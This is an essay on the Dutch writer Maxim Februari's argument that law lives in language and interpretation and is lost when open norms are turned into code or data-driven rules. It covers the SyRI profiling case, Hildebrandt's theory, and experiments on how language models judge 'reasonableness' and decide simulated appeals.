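# Maxim Februari on language, interpretation and open norms in law

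## Open norms, interpretation and the translation of law into software

Maxim Februari (born 1963) is a Dutch novelist, philosopher, lawyer and newspaper columnist. He argues that law exists in language, judgment and public debate, and that a society loses its law when its rules are turned into executable code or derived from data. He studied law, philosophy and art history in Utrecht and took his doctorate in Tilburg in 2000 with *Een pruik van paardenhaar & Over het lezen van een boek*, part scholarly study and part novel. It is about the economist Amartya Sen's theorem that no procedure for collective choice can always adopt what everybody prefers and also always leave individuals the last word on some private matter. His novels include *De literaire kring* (2007, in English *The Book Club*) and *Klont* (2017), and he has written columns for de Volkskrant and NRC. *Maxim Februari*, a profile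 page by the Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW), also mentions his part in a lawsuit against the Dutch state over SyRI, a system for profiling citizens by risk.

The Dutch term *rechtsstaat*, usually translated as "the rule of law", means a state in which all power is subject to law. In *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, her inaugural lecture as professor of legislation at the Open Universiteit, Lokin (2026) gives four principles for it: the government has only the powers that a statute gives it; the legislature, executive and courts keep one another in balance; judges are independent; and the state respects fundamental rights. Hildebrandt, in *Computationeel tegenspel*, ties principles of this kind to the flexibility of natural language. In practice, they depend on people who can read a legal text, say what it means, and encounter others who read it differently.

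### What a legal text leaves open

Interpretation means deciding what a legal text means for a particular case. Some interpretation is unavoidable even where the words are plain, because rules have what the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), called an "open texture". For example, a rule that bars vehicles from a park clearly applies to an ordinary car, but it may or may not apply to a toy car with an electric motor. Hart thought that no drafter could remove such doubts, because nobody can foresee every combination of facts, and the aim of a rule is unsettled for facts nobody foresaw. The people who banned vehicles wanted peace in the park, but they never decided how much peace to give up for a child with a toy car, so somebody has to decide that when the case arises.

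Dutch lawyers distinguish *wetstoepassing*, applying a rule, from *rechtsvinding*, finding the law. When a lawyer applies a rule, the facts fit it and the conclusion follows. When finding the law, a lawyer must first work out what the law is for these facts, using the text, its purpose, earlier judgments and the interests at stake. Lokin, who refers to the jurist Paul Scholten for the distinction, uses it to mark the limit of automation, arguing that a machine can decide by rule but cannot reason legally. That machines cannot reason legally is a strong claim in 2026, when language models can write legal argument, but it holds for software that runs rules that people fixed in advance, which is the kind most of this debate has been about.

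An open norm is a rule whose content the legislature deliberately leaves open. The standard Dutch example is *redelijkheid en billijkheid*, "reasonableness and fairness". Under the Civil Code, creditor and debtor must behave towards each other by that standard. A rule that binds them, whether it comes from statute, custom or their own contract, does not apply where the result would be unacceptable by the same standard. To determine what reasonableness and fairness require, a judge must consider generally accepted legal principles, fundamental convictions about law in the Netherlands, and the social and personal interests involved. The code gives no closed list of factors and does not assign them weights.

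Hesselink (1999), in *De Redelijkheid en Billijkheid in het Europese Privaatrecht*, reports general agreement among legal authors that a good-faith clause of this type does not contain a rule, or at least not one like most others in a code. Cartwright, in *Redelijkheid en billijkheid*, describes the good-faith principle as part of the Dutch lawyer's "DNA" but foreign to the English lawyer. The Dutch therefore have an unusual amount to lose if it cannot be translated into software.

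### Encoding two rules

Suppose a statute grants an allowance only to people who are adults on the date of application. Lokin uses this condition to illustrate how an agency turns a statute into executable code, meaning legal rules written as software that produces or enforces a decision when it runs. The program needs the applicant's date of birth $b$, the date of application $a$, and one comparison:

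$$b + 18 \text{ years} \le a$$

If the minimum age is 18, an applicant born on 13 June 2008 fails the test on 12 June 2026 and passes it a day later. Nobody needs to know anything else about her to apply the test, and any two officials or computers will reach the same result.

Even here, someone had to interpret the statute before turning it into code. They had to decide whether the date of application is the day she sends the form or the day it arrives, and when a person born on 29 February 2008 turns eighteen, since 2026 has no 29 February. But a legislature can settle these questions once for everybody and lose very little. Rules like this one are the easiest to handle in "rules as code", the practice of drafting or analysing legislation so that software can apply it.

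Errors arise more quickly when the program measures a proxy for the legal term. Cars with trailers have a lower speed limit in the Netherlands. In 2013 the cameras on some Dutch roads identified trailers by comparing a vehicle's measured length with the standard length for its type, so drivers of camper vans and of cars with bicycle racks got speeding fines. According to the Raad van State (2018), the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, the minister saw no way to correct the wrong fines on his own initiative, so each driver had to appeal.

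AMS Advocaten's *Cancellation of loan agreement and requirements of reasonableness and fairness*, a law firm's note, describes a dispute involving an open norm. A municipality wanted back a site it had lent out, and the parties had apparently agreed on two weeks' notice. The borrower kept animals there and made it plausible that finding them another place would take longer. The municipality could not make it plausible that it would soon have another use for the site. The court set the notice period at three months.

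A programmer who wanted software to reach such decisions might start with a score:

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$$

Here $x_1$ could be the time the borrower needs to move, $x_2$ how long the borrower has used the site, and $x_3$ the urgency of the owner's plans, with a negative weight. If $S$ exceeds some threshold, the notice period becomes longer. Before any borrower appears, the programmer has to choose the factors, how to measure each one, the weights, the threshold and the size of the extension.

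If the programmer never thought of animals, the program has no input for them and can't consider the borrower's best argument. One could add a field for "other circumstances, from 0 to 10", but then the person who fills in the number is doing the interpretation. The weights are a harder problem than the missing factors. The borrower's difficulties counted for so much because the municipality had no plans for the ground. If it had needed the ground the next week to repair a dike, the same animals might have counted for little. A programmer can write extra terms for such combinations, but twenty yes-or-no factors make more than a million of them, and the formula will return an answer even for those nobody considered.

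The Raad van State also argued that an official or judge must interpret a rule before applying it, and that nobody can say in advance and in general which method of interpretation will be right or what it will yield. The right method and its result depend on knowledge of the rule, much of it unspoken, and on knowledge of the world. An algorithm accounts only for the features its makers programmed and leaves out all other circumstances.

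Encoding the norm therefore moves judgment from a judge who has heard both parties to a programmer who has heard neither. This changes how people can contest a reading of the law or a decision that rests on it. In court, the borrower could argue that the animals mattered and that they mattered more than the contract, but within the program she can argue only that someone entered a wrong number. To challenge the weights themselves, she must first know what they are and then go to a judge.

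In 2017 the highest Dutch administrative court ruled on AERIUS, a program that calculated nitrogen deposition for livestock farm permits. It required the ministers responsible to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in full, in time and without waiting for a request. In August 2018 the Supreme Court, in a case about computer-modelled property values, required agencies to make such choices open to inspection, because otherwise citizens and agencies would not be on equal terms in court. These rulings let citizens contest a program, but they do not make it take account of circumstances that its makers left out.

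Encoding an open norm does slower harm to legal development, the change in what the law requires as new readings, judgments and statutes arrive. Judgments on good faith give reasons, which later courts extend, limit or drop. Some lawyers hold that such a decision only prevents injustice in one case and cannot guide later ones, which would leave no development for encoding to interrupt. According to *The concept of good faith*, this view is not generally accepted and does not match how good faith operates in practice. A programmer could encode the case law of a given year rather well, but the code would keep applying that year's law until someone rewrote it. Cases that might have prompted a rewrite would no longer reach a judge unless somebody appealed.

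### Norms that come out of data

A second kind of system derives its standard from patterns in data instead of running rules that people wrote down. Analysts feed records of past cases into statistical or machine-learning software, which builds a model of the features associated with earlier fraud or error, and the agency uses the model to select people for checks. The resulting standard of behaviour or selection is a data-driven norm, which no legislature adopted. Lokin adds that people still choose the input data and the indicators, so even these norms have human authors of a sort, though those authors did not have to defend them in parliament.

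The Raad van State described municipalities that used algorithms to select possible cases of welfare fraud, based on two to three hundred variables covering twenty-five years. Such a selection is based on correlation, while statutes generally depend on what a person did and what it caused. Someone may come under suspicion because of a postcode, without having any of the traits that the model associates with it. An applicant can read the age rule and see whether she meets it, but a person selected by a risk model often has no written condition to read, and the official may not be able to explain the selection either.

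Dutch legislation already treated the two kinds of system differently in 2018. The act that implements European data protection law gave a general basis for automated decisions where a statutory duty or public task made them necessary. It gave no such basis for decisions by profiling, because the legislature saw a greater risk of discrimination there. Lokin draws a similar line for generative AI. She thinks a decision to grant a benefit or impose a fine must rest on decision rules and data traceable to a statute, not on probabilities calculated from other people's histories. Her argument would hold even if the models became excellent at legal work.

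### What Dutch scholars and advisers had concluded by 2020

In the 1980s, researchers in the Netherlands put a lot of work into turning legal language into formal rules. Some of the resulting expert systems were used for tax, social security, alimony and sentencing. Judges have much discretion in sentencing, so the sentencing systems presumably helped them compare cases. The expert systems did not spread much further. Reviewing a report by the lawyer Anna Berlee in *Juristen & digitalisering*, Prins (2020) attributes this mainly to the countless open norms in Dutch law, such as reasonableness and fairness. She does not find this reassuring, because lawyers who tell themselves that a machine will never fully replace them may fail to notice the many small steps by which their work changes anyway.

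In his 2000 dissertation, *Digitale disciplinering*, the public administration scholar Stavros Zouridis studied automation inside the government agencies that process student grants and traffic fines in bulk. According to Lokin's summary, he found that automation can serve the rule of law by helping agencies stay within the statute, making their decisions predictable and treating like cases alike. He also found that it threatens the relative openness of legal rules, which leaves room to weigh interests in the individual case. Both findings follow from a program's inability to consider anything it does not list, whether an unusual circumstance or a dislike of the applicant. Zouridis also asked whether legislation still steered the agencies or was gradually becoming a by-product of their organisation and their computers.

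Zouridis returned to the subject in 2018 with Van Eck and Bovens. *Algoritmische rechtstoepassing in de democratische rechtsstaat* describes how officials who once knew their clients first moved to entering forms on a screen, and then mostly left the process. In 2014 software made 77 percent of all decisions on child benefit, a scheme with just under two million recipients. It also handled about 90 percent of the eleven million income tax returns filed each year. Case officers had lost almost all their discretion, while system designers and data analysts had gained some. The designers decided which data to use, which systems to connect and which gaps in the legislation to accept or repair. Neither group ever saw an individual case, and nobody could use the rules they wrote to check how the agency had interpreted the statute.

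Van Eck and colleagues count it as a gain that citizens no longer depend on the prejudices and moods of officials, and they do not want to return to the old offices. Their remedies aim to make encoded rules open to review at certain points. They would give decision rules a formal legal status, so that an outside body must advise on them beforehand, and would oblige agencies to publish them. They also repeat Zouridis's 2000 proposal for a hardship clause in every statute that computers carry out, which would require a test of reasonableness in individual cases. In effect, this would restore an open norm as a fallback to the closed one. German law avoids the need for such remedies by allowing an agency to fully automate a decision only if a statute permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment.

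The Raad van State gave its own warning in unsolicited advice on 31 August 2018. It feared that citizens would face decisions whose rules they could not trace, and a "robot-like equality" that ignored their circumstances. It also described a circular problem that better programming will not solve. Citizens and politicians ask for tailored decisions, so legislators refine the rules. The refined rules are complex, and at high volumes this complexity forces agencies to automate. Automation requires standardisation, which undermines tailoring.

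Its recommendations were moderate. Agencies should state in each decision which decision rules they used and which data came from other agencies, and a person should reconsider an automated decision when a citizen objects. The advice conceded that individual attention to every case might be unworkable for agencies that make hundreds of thousands of decisions a month, and that the least capable citizens are also the least likely to object. The government published the advice without a point-by-point reply. According to van Eck and colleagues, it later responded that agencies and legal practice should apply the existing principles of good administration.

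## Februari's argument from the early writing to the 2023 book

Februari wrote about rule by data in a novel before he went to court over it. In *Klont* ("Lump", 2017), a young intellectual named Alexei Krups warns that a lump of data and algorithms has taken on a life of its own and threatens the world. Februari explains the legal side of this worry more clearly in an interview with Amnesty International, apparently from the spring of 2019. He says that breaking the law is very important to the rule of law. He argues that gay marriage would not exist if nobody had ever broken the laws on sexual morality, and that women's emancipation was possible only because women began to break the law.

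The interviewer adds two cases. A black woman who illegally sits at the front of a bus can bring the matter before a judge, and the public then sees a law it can argue about. A Moroccan boy whose travel card no longer opens a station gate can jump over the gate, but after his arrest he cannot show that the data behind it are unjust, because the rule that kept him out is hidden in an algorithm. His problem is that he has no text to dispute, not that he cannot disobey. Publishing the rule would help him a good deal, provided somebody can put it into words.

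Februari also distrusts the word "optimise". People who say they are optimising children's health have already decided what health and a good life are. They present these decisions as a technical matter, which leaves their opponents little to dispute.

### The case against SyRI

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) linked personal data from many files, including data on possessions, schooling, pensions, debts, energy and water use, and even applications for a walking frame or a dog licence. The software worked with code names and flagged people whose combination of data looked risky. Analysts at the inspectorate of the Ministry of Social Affairs then drew up a register with the real names, which other authorities could consult. Officials had worked this way before, under the name Black Box, but had no statutory basis for it until a new chapter was added to an existing act in 2014. Nobody told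 the people in the register, who might notice something only when a tax inspector or an intervention team came to the door.

In Capelle aan den IJssel, where the ministry used SyRI in 2016, investigators found no fraud by 62 of the 113 people SyRI had flagged. Amnesty correctly concludes that the algorithm was wrong more than half the time, but it may still have done far better than random checks, and the error rate shows little without a figure for those. Februari's objection does not depend on the error rate. He says that the data are not neutral facts, because somebody chose them, and that officials who judge by profile no longer judge the individual. He also calls the practice a Dutch social credit system, which is an exaggeration, because a flag led to an investigation and not to a ban from high-speed trains, as in the Chinese case he has in mind.

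In December 2018 the junior minister told parliament that SyRI did not yet use self-learning algorithms and worked with a decision tree. If so, SyRI was closer to executable code than to a data-driven norm. People had presumably chosen the tree's branches, which the government kept secret.

A coalition of civil society organisations, led by the Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, sued the state. Februari and the novelist Tommy Wieringa joined as individual citizens, at the suggestion of the human rights lawyer Channa Samkalden. The state's lawyer replied that their individual complaints were inadmissible because the government looked at groups, not individuals. This defence supports Februari's argument more than the error rate does, because by the state's own account a resident had no standing to object while the software was being used on her neighbourhood.

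On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the use of SyRI was unlawful. According to Hildebrandt's summary, the court found a breach of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because the possible gains in detecting fraud did not outweigh a considerable intrusion into private life combined with a lack of transparency and contestability. The court also quoted the Raad van State's warning that an agency relying on a self-learning system cannot properly account for its actions or give reasons for its decisions.

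Article 8 allows the state to interfere with private life only where this is "necessary in a democratic society". Those words date from 1950, when nobody had foreseen a system of linked databases like SyRI. The judges had to decide what the words required of such a system, and they did so by weighing interests for which the article gives no weights. This is the work that Februari assigns to interpretation. It was possible because the right is broadly worded, whereas a list of the techniques forbidden in 1950 would not have covered SyRI.

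The judgment is also awkward for him. In the interview he had warned that people who let algorithms prescribe the law are abolishing the rule of law and democracy, but here a court could still use the law to stop the algorithm. The ruling came more than five years after SyRI was first used, though, and it addressed the system itself, not how the system had assessed any individual. Because the court based its decision on proportionality, a government could also try again with better safeguards.

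### A farewell to law

On 1 October 2020, eight months after the judgment, Februari gave a lecture for the Raad voor het Openbaar Bestuur (ROB), the Council for Public Administration, which advises the Dutch government and parliament. According to van Ommeren's *Recht zonder ziel* (2024), he spoke in the lecture of a farewell to law. The published text has a more sober title, translated as "How the use of data technology changes the character and working of law".

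The first chapter of the Raad voor het Openbaar Bestuur's *Sturen of gestuurd worden?* (2021) opens with a passage from the lecture that is more careful than the phrase about a farewell. Februari says that hype and horror may each be an incomplete picture, but that there are reasons to think they are correct together. Data technology can quickly solve real information problems and also worsen the human rights situation, and it can bring both more efficient government and the decline of law. Which of the two deserves more attention depends on what one finds important in life, and the state, so far under the spell of the hype, could spend more time on the horror. Showing that a system works well therefore does not refute Februari, because he expects it to work well and thinks the law may decline anyway.

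The council borrowed his two terms, said it wanted to take a position between them, and reached a milder conclusion. It saw an "accountability gap" in which politicians no longer see what programmers make of a statute and programmers no longer see how their code affects people. Its examples were SyRI and the childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority used data analysis and wrongly labelled citizens as fraudsters.

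To close the gap, the council relied on public accountability as the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it. Someone explains their conduct to a forum, which can ask further questions, pass judgment and impose sanctions. The forum can be parliament, a court, a regulator or the general public. The council drew up twenty-five questions for this purpose, including what problem the data should solve, whether officials can explain the analysis in plain language, which errors are tolerable, and whether a citizen can reach a person who will explain a decision and, if necessary, reconsider it. The council also wanted the limits that come out of these debates written into law.

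This would have helped a lot with SyRI. If the ministry had answered such questions in 2014, local politicians could have refused to take part, and residents would have known that something was going on. But the council asks who is accountable for a system, while Februari asks whether what the system does is still law. An agency could fully explain its decision tree in public and go on sorting people with it. A resident could then debate the tree in the town hall but still be unable to argue her own case when it is applied to her. Only the council's question about reaching a person comes close to addressing that. The council also conceded that some algorithms find patterns that nobody can explain afterwards, so nobody can account for them.

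The SyRI judgment had not settled the matter in politics either. The council reported that critics were already calling a pending bill on data sharing between public and private bodies "Super SyRI", and cited Februari's lecture on the public concern about the bill.

### The argument of *Doe zelf normaal*

*Doe zelf normaal* (2023), roughly "Act normal yourself", is a book-length essay about law at a time when governments use data technology to respond to one emergency after another. The Nederlands Letterenfonds, the Dutch literature foundation, describes it in *Give us a break*, named after the book's English title. People are caught between a climate crisis that calls for drastic action and technology that is supposed to solve such crises and takes over more and more decisions. According to van Ommeren, the central question is whether people still have a say in formulating legal and moral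 norms or must obey norms that emerge from large amounts of data.

Februari's answer starts from the claim that people of flesh and blood must make norms, in an "embodied conversation" and in natural human language. The emeritus professor Arie Graafland (2023), who reviewed the book for *Wynia's Week*, lists courtrooms, reading groups, cafés, talk shows and parliament as the places where this conversation happens. In Graafland's paraphrase, norms and values cannot be stated as unambiguously as code. That is close to what lawyers mean by an open norm, but neither reviewer attributes the term to Februari, and he does not use it in the Amnesty interview or in the lecture passage that the council printed. His claim is also broader than the lawyers', because it covers every norm that people have to agree on, including a plain age limit.

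It is less obvious why the conversation has to be embodied, since the debate Februari wants to protect includes written judgments and letters to newspapers. Perhaps he means that those who make a norm should also have to live under it and be able to suffer from it. That reading fits the next step, in which the conversation turns its participants into a self-regulating legal community whose members deliberate about what is good and desirable, and set, debate and revise the norms that bind them. Februari does not think such a community can include non-human members, a claim he developed further in 2025.

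Data systems, he goes on, treat people as sources of data and no longer as beings who set norms. Suppose sensors record that most drivers in a street do 60 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50. From the record alone, a city could equally well raise the limit or put up a camera. To choose, somebody needs a view of what the street is for, and the parents and commuters who use it will probably disagree. An engineer can instruct the software to minimise accidents or travel time, but then the engineer has set the norm. Better data on people's preferences would not solve this either. Many smokers support a smoking ban, so a system that inferred the rule they want from their behaviour would get it wrong.

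In the last step, coercion takes the place of law. A legal rule addresses somebody who can understand it, obey it, object to it, or break it and take the consequences, whereas a barrier needs no such person. Februari's example is the QR code that people had to show to enter certain places during the pandemic. As Graafland retells it, the phone became more than a vaccination booklet because the phone, not a human being, enforced the rule. Digital code also steers behaviour more effectively than a statute and skips the slow procedures that legal rules go through. If the government put this pass into a digital wallet with other passes and tied citizens' social media profiles to it, coercion would have replaced law.

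The pass itself supports a weaker conclusion. The Dutch parliament adopted an act for it in 2021, and opponents kept attacking it in the press and in court. At a restaurant, someone still had to scan the code and could let a guest in anyway. The wallet with the profiles is hypothetical, and it is frightening as much for its purpose as for its automation.

A purer test is a car that cannot exceed the speed limit, which the Letterenfonds summary uses to raise the question of whether laws are still laws if nobody can break them. In an ordinary car, a woman driving an injured man to hospital might speed, receive a fine and plead necessity before a judge, who may let her off and explain why. In the limited car, she arrives late but commits no offence, so there is no hearing, and no judge says what the speed limit requires in an emergency. The limit is still law, because a legislature adopted it,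 a court can review it and the next parliament can repeal it. Bollards have also physically stopped cars for a long time, and people still regard traffic law as law.

Automatic enforcement therefore removes the chance to disobey, which matters only because a breach is one way for a hard case to reach a judge. Februari's examples of gay marriage and women's emancipation suggest how much legal development can depend on such breaches. But there are other ways to reach a judge, and the claimants against SyRI got their ruling without having to break any rule. "Coercion replaces law" fits a rule that nobody can break, nobody can read and no court will review, and neither SyRI nor the QR pass was such a rule.

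### What Februari takes from Hildebrandt

Februari calls Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal philosopher in Brussels and Nijmegen, the author who is "always right". The title of her book *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015) refers both to the purposes of law and to its possible end, which she fears as he does. The two also planned to meet in public at an evening in Amsterdam built around excerpts from his then forthcoming book, according to an announcement on the website of her research project, COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt participates in debate on smart technologies and climate change* (2023).

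In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) gives reasons for what Februari mostly asserts. She starts from the fact that people can read the same text in different ways. Anybody who applies a statute therefore has to give reasons for their reading, and whoever disagrees can attack those reasons. An independent court then ends the dispute with a binding decision, for which it too must give reasons. The rule of law needs both the dispute and the binding decision. In her view, this makes law stronger than mechanical enforcement, because people have had the chance to test the norms they live by.

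When law is written as code, as in the notice-period example, a programmer fixes its interpretation before any case arises. Hildebrandt says that this combines enactment, interpretation and application in a single step, whereas the rule of law divides them among legislature, administration and court. Such code "scales the past" because it is built on earlier decisions and cannot go beyond them, and it "freezes the future" because it cannot adapt to circumstances its makers did not foresee.

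In her view, machine learning does not solve this, because nobody can train a model on future data and people change their behaviour once a prediction affects them. *Recht en nabijheid*, a set of slides on the website of the COHUBICOL project, makes the bolder claim that language software trained on historical data predicts in line with the past and so cannot contribute to legal development. This does not follow, because a language model trained on old judgments can propose a reading that no court has adopted, and a court may find it convincing. Hildebrandt makes a stronger argument in *Computationeel tegenspel*, that a forecast of a judgment, however accurate, does not justify it, so the judge still has to build a sound legal argument.

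Februari shares Hildebrandt's central idea that natural language keeps norms open to dispute and code closes them. But his idea of embodied conversation is hard to reconcile with another part of her theory, which ties the rule of law to writing and the printing press. Unlike a speaker, the author of a printed text is not there to correct people who misunderstand it, and so loses control over its meaning. That is how a statute comes to bind the ruler who issued it. Her account is more convincing on this point, because a citizen who will never meet a minister can still hold the minister's own statute against him.

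Hildebrandt and Februari also propose different remedies. The two approaches are compatible, but only Hildebrandt's specifies what designers should build. She accepts that the output of code stays contestable in court as long as the systems remain under the rule of law, and she expects a surge of litigation. She also wants designers to build ways to contest decisions into the software, so that people know a system made the decision, can easily find the button for objecting, and can reach a competent human being. In cases not foreseen in the code, she would let them appeal to concepts such as good faith or unacceptable consequences, an option much like the hardship clause that Zouridis proposed. Februari, as Graafland reports him, wants companies and algorithms to be subject to fundamental rights and to principles such as access to an independent court and the ban on arbitrariness.

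### Van Ommeren and the reviewers

Frank van Ommeren, a professor of constitutional and administrative law who chairs the Dutch association for legislation and sits on the ROB, responded to Februari in his 2023 annual address. He called "the end of law" a big phrase but said there was every reason to pay attention to it. He showed his audience a French print from 1910 in which schoolchildren of the year 2000 have knowledge pumped straight into their heads. He saw in it pupils with no room left for their own interpretation. The danger he took from Februari is that law is reduced to power, with authorities acting on information and no real norm or morality behind the act.

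He was most interested in the legal community. He observed that Dutch lawyers talk about administrative bodies, voters and the people to whom a norm is addressed, but have almost stopped talking about a community that governs itself. He traced this idea to Johan Rudolph Thorbecke, the nineteenth-century statesman who founded the Dutch constitutional system. Thorbecke saw the state as the embodiment of a community in which citizens ruled themselves without privilege, rather than as a mere instrument. He thought people became citizens only by taking part in that community.

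This gives Februari's idea a respectable precedent, but also an old problem. In Thorbecke's day only a small minority of men could vote, which shows that a community can call itself self-governing while leaving out most of the people it governs. Reading groups and talk shows favour people who speak easily. The Raad van State had already pointed out that the least capable citizens are the least likely to object to a decision, and data can at least register people who never take part in the debate. Februari needs to explain how such people can join the conversation, or his legal community will consist of those who are good at talking.

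The Letterenfonds, a foundation that promotes Dutch books, prints warm press quotations about Februari. One critic praises him for searching without ready answers. Graafland is also favourable, with two reservations. Februari hopes for much from the social sciences and the humanities, but Graafland replies that it depends on which sociology and which political philosophy. Graafland also trusts the courts less than Februari does, because he thinks climate policy has politicised the law too far. He refers to the complaint that, since the Urgenda case, judges have justified their interventions by a supposed scientific need to bypass democratic procedure.

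In Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut greenhouse gas emissions, relying in part on Article 8, the provision that the court in The Hague used against SyRI. Because Article 8 is broadly worded, judges could interpret it both to stop a secret profiling system and to set a national emissions target. A reader who shares Graafland's distrust will want legislators to write narrower rules, the kind that software handles best.

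## The 2025 speech on justice and calculation

Narrower rules would not satisfy Februari, because he thought the Netherlands already had too many rules. He said so on 9 September 2025, in a speech at the opening of the Week van de Rechtsstaat, a week devoted to the rule of law. He had asked in *Doe zelf normaal* who makes norms, and in the speech he asked why law was losing its authority.

### From Hamlet to the quants

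Februari (2025), in *Opening Week van de Rechtsstaat*, starts with a remark by the novelist David Szalay. Szalay had told a newspaper that Hamlet is a hero who shrinks from violence and keeps hesitating, and that Shakespeare put him on stage as a military society was coming to an end. The society that replaced it was based on law and run by people who could think and write. Februari sees the usual definition of the rule of law in this description. He admits that other schemes would fit the history equally well, but he uses this one to show that the change can be reversed. Strong men may return, or people who calculate may push aside people who weigh. He has nothing against the people who calculate, but he doubts that the rule of law would survive a government that replaced moral judgment with arithmetic.

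Most commentators blame the decline of the rule of law on autocrats, geopolitics and populist parties. Februari agrees, and cautiously suggests that digital technology is also displacing the kind of thinking on which law depends. Computers are taking over reading, writing, difficult decisions and the law itself.

He then distinguishes the rule of law from democracy. As a columnist he keeps receiving plans for new electoral systems, citizens' assemblies and referendums, meant to give citizens more power. He thinks this attention to power leaves little room for reasonableness and caution, and he sees a caricature of it in the theory that the will of the people should outweigh rules protecting the individual. His example is a German ruling of August 2025 which, as he tells it, obliged the government to grant asylum to two thousand Afghans. Peter Giesen, a journalist at de Volkskrant, commented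 that more and more citizens see the rule of law as an obstacle to what "the people" want.

Februari says these citizens have a point if law is only a package of rules, because people who can read and write have spent all day making rules, and the country has become as indecisive as Hamlet. Politicians now offer to cut the rules with a chainsaw, and he considers the word "efficiency" in the manifestos for the coming Dutch election one such chainsaw. He proposes instead to stop treating the rule of law as the sum of its rules. He describes it as a state and a society in which justice prevails, and he thinks neither statutes nor computer code can define justice exactly.

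This definition is more demanding than Lokin's four principles, which concern powers, judges and rights. A state could respect all four and still decide many cases badly. Including justice in the definition makes it easier to conclude that an automated state has lost the rule of law, but Februari must also show that automation makes decisions less just.

Februari introduces the calculators with Nate Silver, the American statistician and political analyst, who had told NRC a week earlier that the "quants" had won. They can work out from demographic data what voters want. In Februari's retelling, a Democratic president listens to too many highly educated people to be decisive, and the technology investor Peter Thiel chose Trump because Trump is open to simple conclusions from such calculations. Judging by the interview's headline, Silver also described Trump as someone who takes risks based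 on feeling rather than analysis, which makes the interview poor evidence that governing is now based on calculation.

Februari's argument about the technology companies is stronger. They own the digital infrastructure, write standards, decide how freely people may speak, and in effect make and enforce rules for citizens. But this is an argument about private power, and a company that employed ten thousand clerks to do the same work by hand would be no easier to subject to law. Februari is astonished that Dutch political parties discuss investment in AI without discussing what it will do to the state. He says people worry about losing their jobs, when losing democratic influence is more serious and losing legal protection is more serious still.

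### Informatisering

Students sometimes ask Februari whether engineers could build justice into their systems "by design". He answers that they cannot, and calls the misconception behind the question *informatisering*. In everyday Dutch the word means bringing computers into an organisation, and the speech links to a work of the same title by Galjaard on organisational technology. Februari uses it for the mistake of reducing existence to rule-governed, computable information processing and ignoring every quality of life, language or law that does not fit. He says that people can digitise existence only if they leave most of it out, and that if the quants automate the rule of law anyway, it will no longer be "our" rule of law.

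Another reason he gives is that the pursuit of justice is the work of a moral community, and machines do not belong to it because they do not care how people fare. "They are just not that into us," he says, in English. In his view, machines can make decisions, but they cannot make just ones, because justice arises between people.

One can accept either reason without the other. The argument about rules counts against a statute as much as against a program, but not against a machine that does not apply fixed rules. The argument about community would hold even for a machine that always decided as a good judge would.

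Februari calls the moral community a *demos*, the word he spent the first half of the speech separating from the rule of law. The two uses are compatible if he distrusts the demos as a will that somebody can count but wants it as a group of people who argue, as in the embodied conversation of his book. But the Afghans in his example were not German voters, and the court protected them against an elected government. His moral community must therefore include more people than the electorate, but he does not say who else belongs to it.

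### Machines that read open-ended text

A language model does not need a form with fixed fields. If the municipality that wanted its site back and the borrower with the animals each sent it a letter, the model could generate reasons for three months' notice based on the animals, the lack of plans for the ground and any other circumstance in the letters. Nobody would have chosen weights for those factors beforehand.

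A language model is a computation, so in one sense everything it does follows rules. But those rules turn text into text, using billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote as norms. If human brains turned out to obey computable laws of physics, nobody would conclude that judges had been following a checklist. Februari's phrase "rules and regularities" covers both kinds of rule, but his argument works only against the checklist kind. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well language models handle open norms.

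In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions to 26 models and 500 people recruited online. About half of the people named a legally reasonable quantity for each situation, such as the weeks of delay in a building project, and the others named the ideal quantity. Each model answered the "reasonable" version twenty times, with instructions to give only a number. The distributions of the models' and people's answers differed detectably on 23 of the 25 questions, but the gap was very large on only four. The researchers detected no difference on the building delay or on how many inappropriate comments a colleague may make before somebody reports them.

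One of those four was how long the government may detain immigrants before removal. The median answer was 10 days among people and 90 among the models. Patel and colleagues write that no typical answer from the models was wildly different from the human one, which is hard to reconcile with a ninefold difference. Another was how long an employer may bar a former employee from working for competitors, where the median was 6 months for people and 12 for the models. Asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering, the models almost uniformly answered 24 hours, while people's answers varied more.

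Patel and colleagues say the answers about landlords treated a standard like a rule. The models may have been reproducing actual rules. US immigration law sets a removal period of 90 days after a final order, and several states require 24 hours' notice from landlords. If so, they used the nearest closed norm to fill in an open one, as Februari would predict. But the questions included no facts, so there was little to interpret. The study measures the models' default answers before anyone has argued a case. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025, and Buccafusco told Duke Today, in *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), that the team wants to track how such behaviour changes.

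In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, repeating an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o act more like a judge, but none worked.

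In a later experiment, judges and AI models had to determine which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made errors, while the models made none, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

GPT-4o's input included the description of the defendant, but the description did not affect its decision. If that is a problem, a missing input field did not cause it. Posner and Saran think it is a problem. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their view that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because they can depart from rules that would lead to bad outcomes. She also quotes, with amusement, their argument that GPT-4o must be the worse judge because it decides like a student. That argument is weak, since students may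 follow precedent because teachers grade them on it, and judges may depart from it because they face little penalty for doing so.

It is also unclear whether sympathy for an accused war criminal makes a decision more just. A Washington Post comment, which the law school excerpted in *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, allowed that the result could reflect either human fallibility or superior wisdom. The result would support Februari only if someone showed that the judges' sympathy reflected something that justice required.

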